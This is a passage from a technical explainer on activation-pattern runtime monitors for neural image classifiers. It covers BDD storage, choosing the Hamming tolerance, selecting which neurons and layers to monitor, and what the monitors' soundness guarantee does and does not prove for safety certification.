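| γ = 0 | 3 | 6 |
| γ = 1 | 10 | 7 |
| γ = 2 | 15 | 4 |

Only 0010 still triggers a warning at γ = 2, so a tolerance of 2 is too large for four neurons. The recorded cars met three conditions: the second neuron was on, the third was off, and at least one of the other two was on. Flipping one bit repairs any broken condition, and no bit belongs to two conditions, so a pattern's distance from the recorded set is the number of conditions it breaks. The monitor accepts patterns that break at most one condition at γ = 1 and at most two at γ = 2, and 0010 is the only pattern that breaks all three.

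### How much of the pattern space the monitor accepts

The patterns within distance γ of a single pattern form a ball around it. To count them, choose which i of the d bits differ, for every i up to γ:

V(d, γ) = C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, γ)

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of d. For 40 neurons and γ = 2, the ball contains 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns. For 21 neurons and γ = 3, it contains 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns.

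The stored set is the union of the balls around the recorded patterns, so n different recorded patterns produce a set of at most n · V(d, γ) patterns. For one MNIST digit, with n at most about 6,000 and γ = 2, the set contains at most about 4.9 million patterns, or one in 223,000 of the 1.1 trillion possible ones. At γ = 5, it still contains at most about 0.4% of the possible patterns. A layer of 40 neurons therefore has enough room for a higher tolerance.

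In the stop-sign monitor, each ball covers a much larger share of the possible patterns. At γ = 3 that share is one in 1,343, so a hundred recorded patterns could cover up to 7.4% of the space, and above about 1,340 recorded patterns the upper bound reaches 100% and is no longer useful. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many different patterns the stop signs produced. Balls around similar patterns overlap heavily, so the true share may be well below the bound. In the running example at γ = 1, three balls of five patterns each cover only ten different patterns in total. Developers can compute the exact share from the finished diagram instead of relying on the bound.

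The share of all patterns that the monitor accepts is the probability that it would accept a pattern drawn uniformly at random. Real images, including odd ones, don't produce patterns uniformly at random, so a small share doesn't mean that the monitor stops nearly all novel inputs. For example, the random noise that He and colleagues fed to their networks produced only a few patterns. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying monitors that are too lenient, since one that accepts half of all patterns is probably not much use.

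### One ball is small, many together may not be

A BDD stores a single ball very compactly because a lookup only needs to track how many bits have differed from the recorded pattern so far, not which ones. This count ranges from 0 to γ, and any further difference leads straight to "reject". Each level of the diagram therefore needs at most γ + 1 nodes, and the whole diagram at most (γ + 1)·d.

In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use the same structure to verify networks whose neurons have only two possible output values. They build diagrams for conditions of the form "at least k of these n statements about single bits are true", arranged as a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. Membership in a ball is such a condition, because at least d − γ bits must agree with the recorded pattern. The grid then has (γ + 1)(d − γ) nodes, slightly fewer than the simple limit because a lookup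 can stop as soon as enough bits agree. For 40 neurons and γ = 2, 114 nodes represent all 821 patterns, compared with 40 nodes for the recorded pattern alone.

Combining many balls is harder, because the diagram may have to keep a separate count of differing bits for every recorded pattern that could still be within distance γ of the input. *Bounds on BDD-Based Bucket Elimination* (2023) cites a well-known limit for two diagrams that use the same bit order and test every bit on every path. If they have at most w₁ and w₂ nodes per level, their AND has at most w₁ · w₂. The same limit holds for OR, since swapping "accept" and "reject" in all the diagrams turns AND into OR. A diagram of this kind for one ball at γ = 2 has up to four nodes per level, including one for patterns that have already failed. The limit is therefore 16 nodes per level for two balls and about a million for ten.

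For thousands of balls, that limit is far too high. The argument about beginnings in the previous section gives a better one. A node can exist only if the bits read so far are within γ of the beginning of some recorded pattern. After j bits, at most n · V(j, γ) beginnings qualify, and there are never more than 2^j. Adding up the levels for one MNIST digit gives a limit of about 57 million nodes at γ = 2, compared with about 170,000 for the recorded patterns alone. At 24 bytes per node, 57 million nodes would take up about 1.4 gigabytes. Merging should keep the actual number of nodes well below this limit.

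The stop-sign monitor's diagram could not grow too large, because it covered only 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. A diagram with 21 bits has at most 2^j nodes after j bits, and towards the end the number of different functions of the remaining bits limits it further. Together these limits allow at most 196,605 nodes, whatever the set contains and however large γ is.

Cheng and colleagues write that adding patterns "does not influence performance", because a lookup still takes at most one step per neuron. This is correct for the lookup, but it does not cover the memory or time needed to build the diagram. A hash set that stores only the recorded patterns stays small, but checking an image then takes one lookup for every pattern within distance γ of the image's own. With 40 neurons, that is 821 lookups at γ = 2 and 10,701 at γ = 3. At γ = 3, comparing the new pattern directly with all 6,000 recorded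 ones is quicker.

### Choosing the tolerance

Cheng and colleagues choose γ with a validation set of labelled images that were not used in training and that should resemble the images the network will process in use. They build the monitor at γ = 0, run it on these images, and record how many trigger a warning, along with the warning precision. If the monitor warns far more often than the network errs, they raise γ by one and measure again. They aim for a tolerance at which a misclassification is likely when the monitor warns, but they set no numerical threshold for "likely". Their experiments go up to γ = 2 for the digits and γ = 3 for the stop sign.

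The set stored for each γ contains the sets for all smaller values, so raising γ can only remove warnings. The number of false alarms and the number of errors caught both fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises if the false alarms tend to lie closer to the recorded patterns than the errors do, but nothing guarantees this.

In the earlier example with 1,000 images, a rule that considers only precision would favour the monitor that warned only six times, although that monitor missed 27 of the 30 errors. It would be safer to decide first how many false alarms the application can tolerate, and then choose the smallest γ that stays within that limit. This catches as many errors as the limit allows.

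The definition also uses the same γ for every class. A class with few training images may need a larger γ to avoid false alarms, because its stored set has gaps that a class with many images doesn't have. Developers could easily choose γ separately for each class, since each has its own diagram, but they would then have fewer validation images for each choice.

#### Choosing and reporting on the same images

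According to the founding paper's abstract, the evaluation used a test set, but the results section gives figures for "all validation images", the same kind of data that the method uses to choose γ. Such figures are likely to be too favourable, because the γ that performs best on the validation data can do so partly by luck.

If four tolerances all have a true precision of 30%, and a developer measures each on separate data with 60 warnings, each measurement has a standard error of about six percentage points. The highest of the four measurements will average about 36%, but the chosen monitor's precision in use would still be about 30%. The bias is probably smaller in the founding paper, because the warnings at a higher tolerance are a subset of those at a lower one, so the measurements share much of their random error. Precision also rose at every step in both experiments, by more than selection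 could plausibly explain. The benefit of raising γ therefore looks real, but the precision measured at the final tolerance is an optimistic estimate. It is also the least certain estimate, because the highest tolerance leaves the fewest warnings.

Cheng and colleagues assume that, as long as the data do not shift, the monitor's precision in operation will match its precision on the validation set. Using the validation figures to choose γ undermines this assumption even without a shift. The usual remedy is a third set of labelled images, which developers leave untouched until they have fixed γ. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that training, validation and test sets commonly share no images. This remedy is difficult for an accurate network because there are few errors to divide between the sets. A network that misclassifies 1% of images makes only 100 errors on 10,000 labelled images, and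 splitting the images into two sets leaves about 50 errors for choosing γ and 50 for reporting precision.

A separate test set does not help if the road differs from all the collected data. Cheng found on the laboratory race track that using validation data to enlarge the set of accepted patterns did not reduce false alarms enough. Cheng instead enlarges the set using provable bounds on the effect of small input changes. This can allow different bits to take either value for different training images.

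### What one bit of distance means

The tolerance makes sense only if the network handles inputs similarly when their patterns differ in few bits. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) describes the distance geometrically for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has a boundary in the input space, a flat surface where its weighted sum is zero, and the neuron is on at one side and off at the other. The Hamming distance between two inputs' patterns is the number of these boundaries that a straight line between the inputs crosses.

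The same description fits the monitored layer of a deeper network if the inputs are the outputs of the previous layer, but not if they are the images themselves. In pixel space, the boundaries of later layers are bent, so a straight line can cross one of them twice, turning a neuron on and then off again. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which the Hamming distance from a starting image fell while the distance in pixels grew. This effect was stronger in deeper networks and in those that generalised better. It could help a monitor, since a good classifier should treat very different pictures of a car alike, but it also means that a small Hamming distance is no evidence that two images look similar.

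In an untrained layer with random weights, the Hamming distance between two patterns corresponds to an angle between their inputs. Chaudhari and Moura show that the expected share of differing bits is φ/π, where φ is the angle between the two inputs after adding a constant entry to each. Two differing bits out of 40 then correspond to about 9 degrees. This conversion does not apply to a trained classifier because training makes the weights non-random.

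#### Small crossings and large changes

Every differing bit adds one to the distance, however far the neuron has moved. Take image A from the running example, with outputs 1.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, and compare it with two others:

| Neuron outputs | Pattern | Distance from A's pattern | Largest change in one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 0.6, 0, 0.01 | 1101 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2, 3.0, 0, 0 (image D) | 1100 | 0 | 2.4 |

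The first image gives the next layer almost the same values as A does. The ReLU has no jump at zero, so a neuron that has only just become active contributes almost nothing. Image D has the same pattern as A but gives the next layer very different values.

The tolerance partly makes up for the first problem. Neurons with sums close to zero flip easily between ordinary images, and a monitor with γ = 2 ignores up to two such flips. But it also ignores two neurons that go from 0 to 3.0, and it still cannot detect large changes that flip no bit.

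How much each bit should count can also depend on the weights after the monitored layer. Chaudhari and Moura study networks in which training adjusts only the neurons' added constants. They prove that the squared difference between two inputs' gradients, which measure how the output responds to changes in these constants, is proportional to the Hamming distance between the inputs' activation patterns. Every bit counts equally in this result only because the outgoing weights all have the same size and differ only in sign. With unequal weights, the same calculation would count each bit by the square of its neuron's outgoing weight.

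A designer could define a weighted distance on this basis, but this might make the diagram much larger. According to *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014), a condition that counts all bits equally has a diagram of at most quadratic size, while some weighted conditions need at least 2ⁿ nodes in any bit order, where n grows with the size of the condition. Growth this fast requires finely graded weights. If the weights are small positive whole numbers and the limit is T, a ball needs at most T + 1 nodes per level, because the diagram only has to track a total between 0 and T. Rough weights such as 1, 2 and 3 would therefore be practical, at least for a single ball.

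#### One flipped bit and the network's local formula

Yahiaoui and colleagues prove a lemma that relates Hamming distance to changes in the function the network computes. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, y = Ax + b. The matrix A depends on the pattern because a neuron that is off outputs zero, while one that is on outputs its sum unchanged. If the pattern changes in exactly one bit, A changes by a matrix of rank one.

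A rank-one matrix has the form u·vᵀ, a column of numbers multiplied by a row. It combines the entries of an input x into a single number and moves the output along a fixed direction by that amount. The network's matrix is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices, one of each per layer, and the diagonal entries are the bits of the pattern. Flipping one bit changes one diagonal entry, so the old and new products differ only in the contribution of a single neuron. This difference has rank one, or zero if the neuron's signal never reaches the output. Flipping γ bits therefore changes the matrix by a matrix of rank at most γ.

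The lemma has three conditions:

- The network is fully connected and uses ReLU, with no further function applied to its outputs.
- The pattern covers every neuron in every hidden layer.
- Exactly one neuron differs.

A monitor that reads a single layer does not meet the second condition for the whole network. Two images may differ in one monitored bit and in hundreds of bits elsewhere, so their matrices may have little in common. But the lemma does apply to the end of the digit network, where the monitored layer of 40 neurons receives 80 numbers from the layer before it and passes its result directly to the ten outputs. These steps form a small ReLU network, and the monitor reads all of its hidden neurons. If two patterns differ in one bit, the two 10 × 80 matrices that turn the 80 numbers into class scores differ by a matrix of rank one. The stop-sign monitor has no such guarantee, because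 any of the 63 neurons it does not read may also differ.

Yahiaoui and colleagues conclude that a small distance implies "subtle, low-dimensional differences" in what the network has learned. The lemma supports "low-dimensional" but not "subtle", because the rank is the number of directions in which the output can move and doesn't limit how far it moves. A single differing bit can change the decision from "car" to "truck" if its neuron has a large outgoing weight for "truck" and a sum well above zero. Yahiaoui and colleagues use the distance to group training images before fitting boxes of neuron values. An occasional misleading bit does less harm there than in a monitor that accepts or rejects on the distance alone.

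### More than one bit per neuron

Recording several intervals per neuron would capture some of the large changes that on-off patterns miss. But the two-bit code in Cheng's later monitor does not work with a tolerance, because neighbouring intervals can differ in two bits. If a training image puts a neuron in the second interval, 01, a monitor with γ = 1 also accepts the fourth and highest interval, 11, but rejects the third, 10.

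Cheng, Wu and colleagues use a unary code, in which the number of ones is the number of thresholds that the value has passed:

| Interval | Two-bit code | Distance from second interval | Unary code | Distance from second interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 00 | 1 | 000 | 1 |
| Second | 01 | 0 | 001 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 011 | 1 |
| Highest | 11 | 1 | 111 | 2 |

With the unary code, the Hamming distance between two intervals equals the number of steps between them. For several neurons, the distance is the total number of steps across them, and the enlargement algorithm works unchanged. So the loss of physical meaning that Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe comes from binary numbering, and the unary code avoids it.

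With thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 for the first two neurons, image A's outputs of 1.9 and 0.6 become 011 and 001, while image D's outputs of 0.2 and 3.0 become 001 and 111. The two images, which had identical on-off patterns, are now three bits apart. A value that barely crosses a threshold still adds a full bit to the distance, but a large change now adds more than a small one.

However, unary codes need more bits. Four intervals take three bits per neuron instead of two, so the digit network's 40 neurons would need 120 BDD variables. A layer of 84 neurons would need 252, which exceeds the practical limit of about 200 that Cheng and colleagues give. The tolerance γ also means something different, since a single neuron that moves from the lowest interval to the highest uses up three units of it.

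Cheng, Wu and colleagues use the code to examine a monitor that stores ranges of neuron values, not to decide which images to accept. They look for corners of the monitor's box that it accepts although no training image comes near them. In their example with two neurons, they discard the corner 111000 because it is one bit away from the training pattern 011000. They keep the corner 000111 for testing because it is two bits away from the nearest training pattern, 011111. To do this for all corners at once, they enlarge the set of training patterns by the chosen distance and subtract the enlarged set from the set of corners.

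They then sampled ten points from each of 1,000 such corners in a digit network with 40 monitored neurons, choosing corners more than three bits away from all training patterns. For many of these points, the network gave one digit a high probability. The network can therefore be confident even far from the training data, and the distance can provide information that the top probability does not. But the points were artificial values in the monitored layer, not values produced by images. Cheng, Wu and colleagues also searched for images that would produce values in a given corner. They succeeded in some cases but found it difficult where the corners were small.

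## Choosing which neurons to monitor

Raising the tolerance makes the monitor less strict, and so does including only some of the layer's neurons, called the monitored subset. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for using a subset. First, many layers exceed the diagram's practical limit of about 200 variables. Second, some neurons have little to do with the decision, and a monitor that includes them will warn about differences that don't matter.

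Monitoring even a few irrelevant neurons can cause many false warnings. Suppose ten neurons turn on and off at random, whatever the image shows, while the rest of the layer produces 20 common combinations for a class. Each combination then occurs in 2^10 versions, which makes 20,480 patterns. The roughly 6,000 training images of an MNIST digit can cover less than a third of them, so most ordinary new images would trigger a warning at γ = 0. If the monitor ignores the ten neurons, only 20 patterns remain.

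### The gradient rule

To find the neurons that matter for class c, Cheng and colleagues measure how strongly each one affects that class's output. Write nᵢ for the output of neuron i in the monitored layer and n_c for the network's output for class c. The rule keeps neuron i for class c if

|∂n_c / ∂nᵢ|

is large. The derivative is the rate at which n_c changes as nᵢ changes. Cheng and colleagues borrow the idea from saliency maps, which use similar derivatives to show which pixels affect a classification most. They give no cut-off for "large", so a developer has to decide how many neurons to keep.

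The rule is simplest for the last hidden layer, if the output layer applies no further non-linear function. The output is then a weighted sum:

n_c = w_c1·n₁ + … + w_cd·n_d + b_c

The derivative of the output for class c with respect to nᵢ is the connecting weight w_ci, which is the same for every image. A program can therefore choose the subset of neurons to monitor for each class from the trained weights, without any data.

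In an earlier layer, the derivative depends on the image, because a neuron's signal passes only through those later neurons that are on. For the layer just before the last hidden one,

∂n_c / ∂nᵢ = Σₖ w_ck · pₖ · uₖᵢ

where uₖᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron k of the last hidden layer, and pₖ is the bit of neuron k. Suppose neuron i can reach the output for "car" through two later neurons, and the products of the weights along the two routes are 1.2 and −1.2. The derivative is 1.2 or −1.2 if only one of the later neurons is on, and 0 if both are on or both are off. A developer has to combine such values over many images, and a plain average could come out near zero for a neuron that matters in most of them. Averaging the absolute values avoids this. Cheng and colleagues don't say how they would combine the values, and didn't need to, because both of their image experiments monitor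 the last hidden layer.

### Dropping a neuron in the running example

Suppose the weights from the four neurons to "car" are 2.0, −1.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The fourth neuron has the smallest absolute weight, so the gradient rule drops it first. Its highest output among the recorded cars was 1.7, which added 0.17 to the "car" score, while the first neuron added up to 4.8.

Dropping the neuron frees its bit, so the stored set becomes -10-, as before, and the monitor no longer warns about 0100. Dropping one of the other neurons instead gives these results:

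| Neuron dropped | Weight for "car" | Stored set | Patterns accepted, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 110-, 0101 | 3 |
| first | 2.0 | -10- | 4 |
| second | −1.5 | 1-0-, 0-01 | 6 |
| third | 0.9 | 11--, 01-1 | 6 |
| fourth | 0.1 | -10- | 4 |

Dropping the first neuron gives the same monitor as dropping the fourth, although the first neuron's weight is twenty times larger. In the patterns recorded for cars, the only restriction on these two neurons is that at least one is on, so once the monitor ignores one, the other no longer affects the result. The gradient rule doesn't account for this because it ranks neurons individually, while the stored set depends on their combinations.

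The tolerance uses the same operation, but each round of enlargement frees any one bit at a time, while dropping a neuron permanently frees one chosen bit. At γ = 1, the full monitor accepts ten patterns, including 1000, where the second neuron is off. With the fourth neuron dropped and γ = 0, the monitor rejects that pattern. Developers can combine the two methods in either order with the same result. If they drop the fourth neuron and set γ = 1, the monitor accepts 12 patterns.

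Dropping neurons usually loosens the monitor far more than the tolerance γ does. When a monitor ignores 63 of 84 neurons, as the stop-sign monitor does, each pattern it accepts stands for 2^63 patterns of the full layer, or about nine quintillion. A tolerance of γ = 3 over all 84 neurons accepts only 98,855 patterns around each stored one. At the same γ, dropping neurons can only remove warnings, because two patterns never differ in more bits on a subset than on the full layer. The subset monitor therefore raises no more false alarms than the full one and catches no more errors.

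### What a large weight does not show

A large weight shows that a neuron can change the output, but a bit is useful to the monitor if it rarely changes among ordinary images of the class and often changes when the network is wrong. A neuron for roof racks might have a large weight for "car" and be on for half of all cars. The monitor would record both values, so that bit alone would help little in detecting errors. A neuron with a tiny weight might be off for every car and on for most scooters, so its bit would help detect scooters misclassified as cars.

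The ranking can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Dividing the fourth neuron's incoming weights and added constant by 30, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 30, shrinks its outputs by a factor of 30 but leaves every class score and activation pattern unchanged. Its weight for "car" rises from 0.1 to 3.0, the largest of the four, so the gradient rule would drop the third neuron instead, and the monitor would accept six patterns rather than four. Trained networks are unlikely to contain many differences in scale this large, but ordinary training does not make the scales equal.

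Another weakness is that the rule uses the weights for only one output, while the decision depends on the differences between outputs. A neuron with a weight of 2.0 for every class raises all the scores equally and cannot change the decision, yet it would rank high for every class. The difference w_ci − w_ki would measure neuron i's effect on the choice between classes c and k.

Research on other detectors gives the weight rule some support. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared neurons' weights for a class with their average outputs. For ordinary images of the class, neurons with larger weights tended to have higher outputs. This relation mostly disappeared for pictures of house numbers that the network had wrongly assigned to the class. A neuron with a large positive weight may therefore be on for familiar images and off for some unfamiliar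 ones. But the paper averaged continuous outputs, and those averages do not show how often a neuron's output is above zero.

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, ran a controlled comparison of selection rules, also with continuous values. They removed 70% of the weights into the output layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, and computed the same novelty score each time. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of ordinary images, and measured how many novel images it accepted as well:

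| Weights kept | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|
| All | 58.41% |
| Random 30% | 76.28% |
| 30% with the largest absolute value | 52.81% |
| 30% with the largest product of weight and average output | 34.75% |

Selecting neurons by absolute weight was much better than selecting them at random, but only slightly better than monitoring all of them. Multiplying the weight by the neuron's average output helped far more. This product also stays the same when a neuron's scale changes, so it avoids the rescaling problem.

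Sun and Li attribute the weaker result for absolute weights to large negative weights, which add noise to the score. This explanation may not apply to activation patterns, because the monitor does not add up the neurons' contributions. A neuron with a large negative weight for "car" may well be off for nearly all cars, which would make its bit informative. The experiment is a good reason to test other selection rules, but it does not show which one is best for a binary monitor.

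### Neurons that are always on or always off

Another approach is to select neurons by how they behave on the training images. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe one such method, from *Test case prioritization with neuron valuation based pattern* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2022). For each class, the method selects the neurons whose values before the ReLU are always above or always below zero. It gives each selected neuron an upper or lower bound, set to limit the influence of wrongly classified training images. At runtime it counts the neurons outside their bounds and treats the input as abnormal if the count exceeds a threshold.

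A neuron that is always on for a class contributes a constant bit. Any image that flips this bit differs from every recorded car, although the bit does not help distinguish one recorded car from another. In the running example, the second neuron is always on and the third is always off. A monitor that checks only these two accepts the four patterns matching -10-. A monitor that instead checks the two neurons with the largest absolute weights, the first and second, accepts the eight patterns matching -1--. In this small example, the stable neurons give a stricter monitor for the same number of bits.

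If every bound is zero, the recorded patterns of a class are all identical on the selected neurons, so the stored set at γ = 0 contains a single pattern. A tolerance then only limits the number of flipped bits, and a simple counter can replace the diagram. But the monitor no longer detects unusual combinations of individually normal bits, so it accepts 0100, one such combination that the full monitor rejected.

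Stability within one class also doesn't guarantee that an unusual input will flip a neuron's bit. Some neurons are off for practically every image of every class, so their bits are probably useless for monitoring. A better rule would select neurons that are stable within a class but behave differently on other inputs, such as training images of other classes.

The best figures on how stable neurons behave on new images come from formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, built one pattern per digit from neurons throughout the hidden layers of an MNIST network. They included a neuron if it was in the same state for at least a share δ of the digit's training images, and they required an exact match. Added up over the ten digits, their counts for the 10,000 test images are:

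| δ | Images matching their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |

Even with neurons that never changed state in training, 2.5% of the test images failed to match their own digit's pattern. At δ = 0.99, 22% failed. Each neuron added at this threshold may be in its less common state for up to 1% of the training images, and these exceptions add up over hundreds of neurons. Tolerating some differences from the pattern would remove some of these mismatches. The counts are not enough to calculate a monitor's catch rate, because a match with another digit's pattern matters to a monitor only if the network also predicts that digit.

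The strict rule can also yield no pattern at all. Geng and colleagues report that this happened at δ = 1 for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so they had to use lower values of δ.

### How the rules compare

No published experiment appears to compare these rules in the diagram monitor. Cheng and colleagues used the gradient rule for one class and reported no results for the full layer, a random subset or any other selection. Cheng later called selecting a subset a "straightforward" extension. It is straightforward to program, since the diagram has fewer variables, but that does not settle which neurons to choose.

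The closest comparison on binary patterns again comes from verification. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with the stable neurons for a digit at δ = 0.99 and tested them one by one, removing each one if a verification program could still prove that the network assigns the matching inputs to that digit. For the digit 0, this removed over a third of the neurons, reducing the pattern from 751 to 480, and raised the share of unseen zeros that matched from 71.5% to 98.8%.

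This supports ignoring neurons that don't affect the decision, but it provides little evidence about catching errors. The proof guarantees that the network will answer "0", not that the image shows a zero, and a runtime monitor already has the network's answer when it looks up the pattern. There was also no control that removed randomly chosen neurons, and removing any 271 neurons would have let at least as many zeros match as before.

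In the same work, Geng, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of pattern on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network err. On VGG-19, a large photo classifier, the full patterns and the estimated minimal ones both rejected every adversarial example, so the test doesn't show which kind detects them better. The test was also easy, because each pattern matched only about 40% of its class's training images. A monitor that strict would reject too many ordinary photos to be usable.

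Two further studies compare selected neurons with random ones, though not for monitoring. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) chose neurons by their relevance to the decision and then altered the most relevant pixels of the input. In two digit-recognition networks, with 120 and 84 neurons in the layer before the output, the selected neurons' values changed by more than 4.18 on the paper's distance measure, compared with about 1 for randomly chosen neurons. The selected neurons were more sensitive to these changes, but they might also react to harmless ones and cause false alarms.

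*NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses neurons in language models to detect factual errors. It compares selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers. On one trivia dataset, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size, but random sets of a few hundred neurons could recover much of the signal. If image classifiers behave similarly, the selection rule matters most for small subsets and much less near the 200-variable limit.

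The missing experiment would be easy to run. The digit network's monitored layer has only 40 neurons, so the full layer can serve as a reference. A researcher could pick ten neurons by each rule, draw many random sets of ten, choose γ for each monitor so that all have about the same false-alarm rate, and compare their catch rates on separate images. The false-alarm rates need to match because otherwise a subset that merely produces a stricter monitor would look better at catching errors.

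### Which layer to read

The layer must be chosen before the neurons, and the evidence on which layer to choose is just as indirect, because it comes from a different kind of monitor. Henzinger and colleagues used their box monitor to compare the last three hidden layers of the MNIST network, singly and in every combination. They trained the network on some of the digits and used the others as novel inputs. When the network was trained on most of the digits, monitoring the last hidden layer alone was good enough. When it was trained on only a few, combining layers detected more novel inputs than any single layer did, and most of the additional warnings were correct.

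They gave each layer its own monitor and accepted an image only if all the monitors did. The same arrangement would suit the diagrams, because the three layers have 160, 80 and 40 neurons and each fits within the 200-variable limit, while a joint diagram would need 280 variables. Separate diagrams miss unusual combinations across layers, and their false alarms add up, so three monitors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each could together reach 3%. Earlier layers may also need a higher tolerance, because their patterns vary more from image to image. No one seems to have published this comparison for the diagram monitor.

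Cheng and colleagues write that the method also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at many positions in the image. This is correct, since a program can treat such a layer as a fully connected one in which most weights are zero. But convolutional layers are large. The second one in the digit network has 20 channels of 8 × 8 neurons, or 1,280 neurons, if the layers add no border (padding) to their inputs. A diagram with 200 variables could cover less than a sixth of them. Each neuron also responds to a feature at one position, so moving a digit by a few pixels may change many bits. Later detectors avoid this by first condensing each channel to a single value.

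### Different neurons for different classes

The gradient rule usually selects a different subset of neurons for each class, because the weights differ. This doesn't complicate storage or lookup, because each class already has its own diagram and the network computes all the neurons anyway. The monitor only needs a list of which bits to read for the predicted class. If the subsets differ in size, the same γ is looser for a small subset than for a large one, which is another reason to set γ separately for each class.

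A more serious problem is that the monitor may leave out the neuron that would have revealed the error. For example, a network that classifies cars and scooters might have a neuron for handlebars, with a weight of 3.0 for "scooter" and 0.1 for "car". If the network mistakes a scooter for a car, the monitor checks only the neurons selected for "car", which don't include the handlebar neuron. Ranking neurons by the largest difference between their weight for "car" and their weight for any other class would include it.

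Monitoring a different subset of neurons for each class also makes it easier for one image to match the stored patterns of two classes. If the subsets for "car" and "truck" share no neurons, no accepted car pattern can conflict with an accepted truck pattern. An image that produces one of each would pass whether the network classified it as a car or a truck. Patterns can conflict only at neurons monitored for both classes. For a layer with no more than about 200 neurons, the simplest precaution is to monitor the same neurons for every class.

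## What a warning proves and what silence does not

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka claim that their monitor's warnings are always genuine, and that this makes the monitor easier to certify for use in cars. A warning is genuine only in the sense that the activation pattern is missing from the stored set, and the network's answer may still be right.

### The soundness argument

The argument has three premises:

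1. The algorithm adds the pattern of every correctly classified training image to the set for its class.
2. Enlargement keeps every recorded pattern and adds exactly those within γ bits of one.
3. The lookup is exact, so it ends at "reject" only if the pattern is not in the set.

If the monitor warns when the network assigns a new image to class c, then no correctly classified training image of class c has an activation pattern within γ bits of the new image's pattern. This is true regardless of how accurate the network is or where the image comes from. If the monitor does not warn, at least one of those training images has a pattern within γ bits of the new image's.

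There is also an unstated premise that the network in the vehicle computes the same patterns as the network the developers used to build the monitor. If the vehicle's chip rounds numbers differently, a neuron with a sum very close to zero may flip, and even a training image could trigger a warning. Developers can avoid this by recording the patterns on the same type of hardware.

The conclusion covers only correctly classified images of the predicted class. In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues go further and describe a warning as a report that "the decision is not based on the training data". But image E in the running example is a training image of a car that the network classifies as a truck, so its pattern 0011 is in neither set unless another image put it there. If the camera captures the same view again, the monitor may warn about an image that was in the training data. The warning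 is still useful because the network misclassifies that image. The digit network classified 99.34% of its training images correctly, so about 400 of the 60,000 MNIST images were misclassified, as image E was.

The pattern may also be common in another class. If the network mistakes a scooter for a car, hundreds of training scooters may have produced the same pattern, but the monitor checks only the set for "car".

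Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a simpler version with one set for the whole dataset and no check for correct classification. A warning from that version proves more, because it means no image of any class in the dataset has a similar pattern. But this version warns less often, because it also accepts patterns from other classes and from misclassified images.

All these statements are about patterns, and an image that looks almost identical to a training image can still have a new pattern. Cheng's later monitor avoids this problem by using provable bounds on the effect of small input changes. If the changes apply to pixels, a warning from this monitor proves that every training image differs from the new one by more than Δ in at least one pixel, where Δ is the largest change considered.

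### When a warning would prove an error

Henzinger and colleagues give a condition under which a warning would prove the network wrong. They call a monitor's stored region converged if no further input from the known classes would enlarge it. For activation patterns, this means the set for "car" already contains the pattern of every car the network could classify correctly. If the network then answers "car" and the monitor warns, the image cannot show a car.

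The set of recorded on-off patterns must eventually converge, because only finitely many patterns exist. But 40 neurons allow 1.1 trillion patterns, and no collection of images can show that the last new one has appeared. Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by also building their box monitor from the test images of the known classes, which removed the false warnings. A developer cannot do this with images the car has yet to encounter, and each false warning in operation proves that the set had not converged.

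### Whether the guarantee helps with certification

The founding paper calls its result a "sure guarantee" and contrasts it with "almost-sure" statements, which hold with probability 1. In practice, statistical guarantees are usually weaker than that. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, aim for one of the form

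P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where err is the probability that the network is wrong, and ε and δ are small numbers. The error rate is at most ε, with a remaining chance of less than δ that this limit is wrong.

The main objection to the certification claim is that the guarantee concerns membership in a finite list, whereas a safety case needs error rates. A safety case is the documented evidence and structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a defined environment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend measurable requirements for detectors, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. The soundness argument provides neither rate. If developers set γ to the number of monitored neurons, the monitor accepts every pattern and never warns, yet the guarantee still holds because there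 is no warning that could violate it. Bensalem and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a monitor that warns on every input and so makes the network safe but useless.

The error rate that matters most is the one among accepted inputs. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counts an output of "uncertain" as correct, so it may be enough to show that the network's error rate stays below a set limit on the inputs that the detector accepts. Cheng was also the lead author on the founding paper. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the monitor was silent on 950, of which the network misclassified 15. The error rate was therefore 1.6% among accepted images, compared with 3% overall. Developers have to measure this rate because the soundness argument does not cover it.

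Cheng, Wu and colleagues propose statistical hypothesis tests to check whether the network's error rate on accepted images is below a set limit. Strict limits require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the network misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 accepted images, developers need about 30,000 accepted images with no errors.

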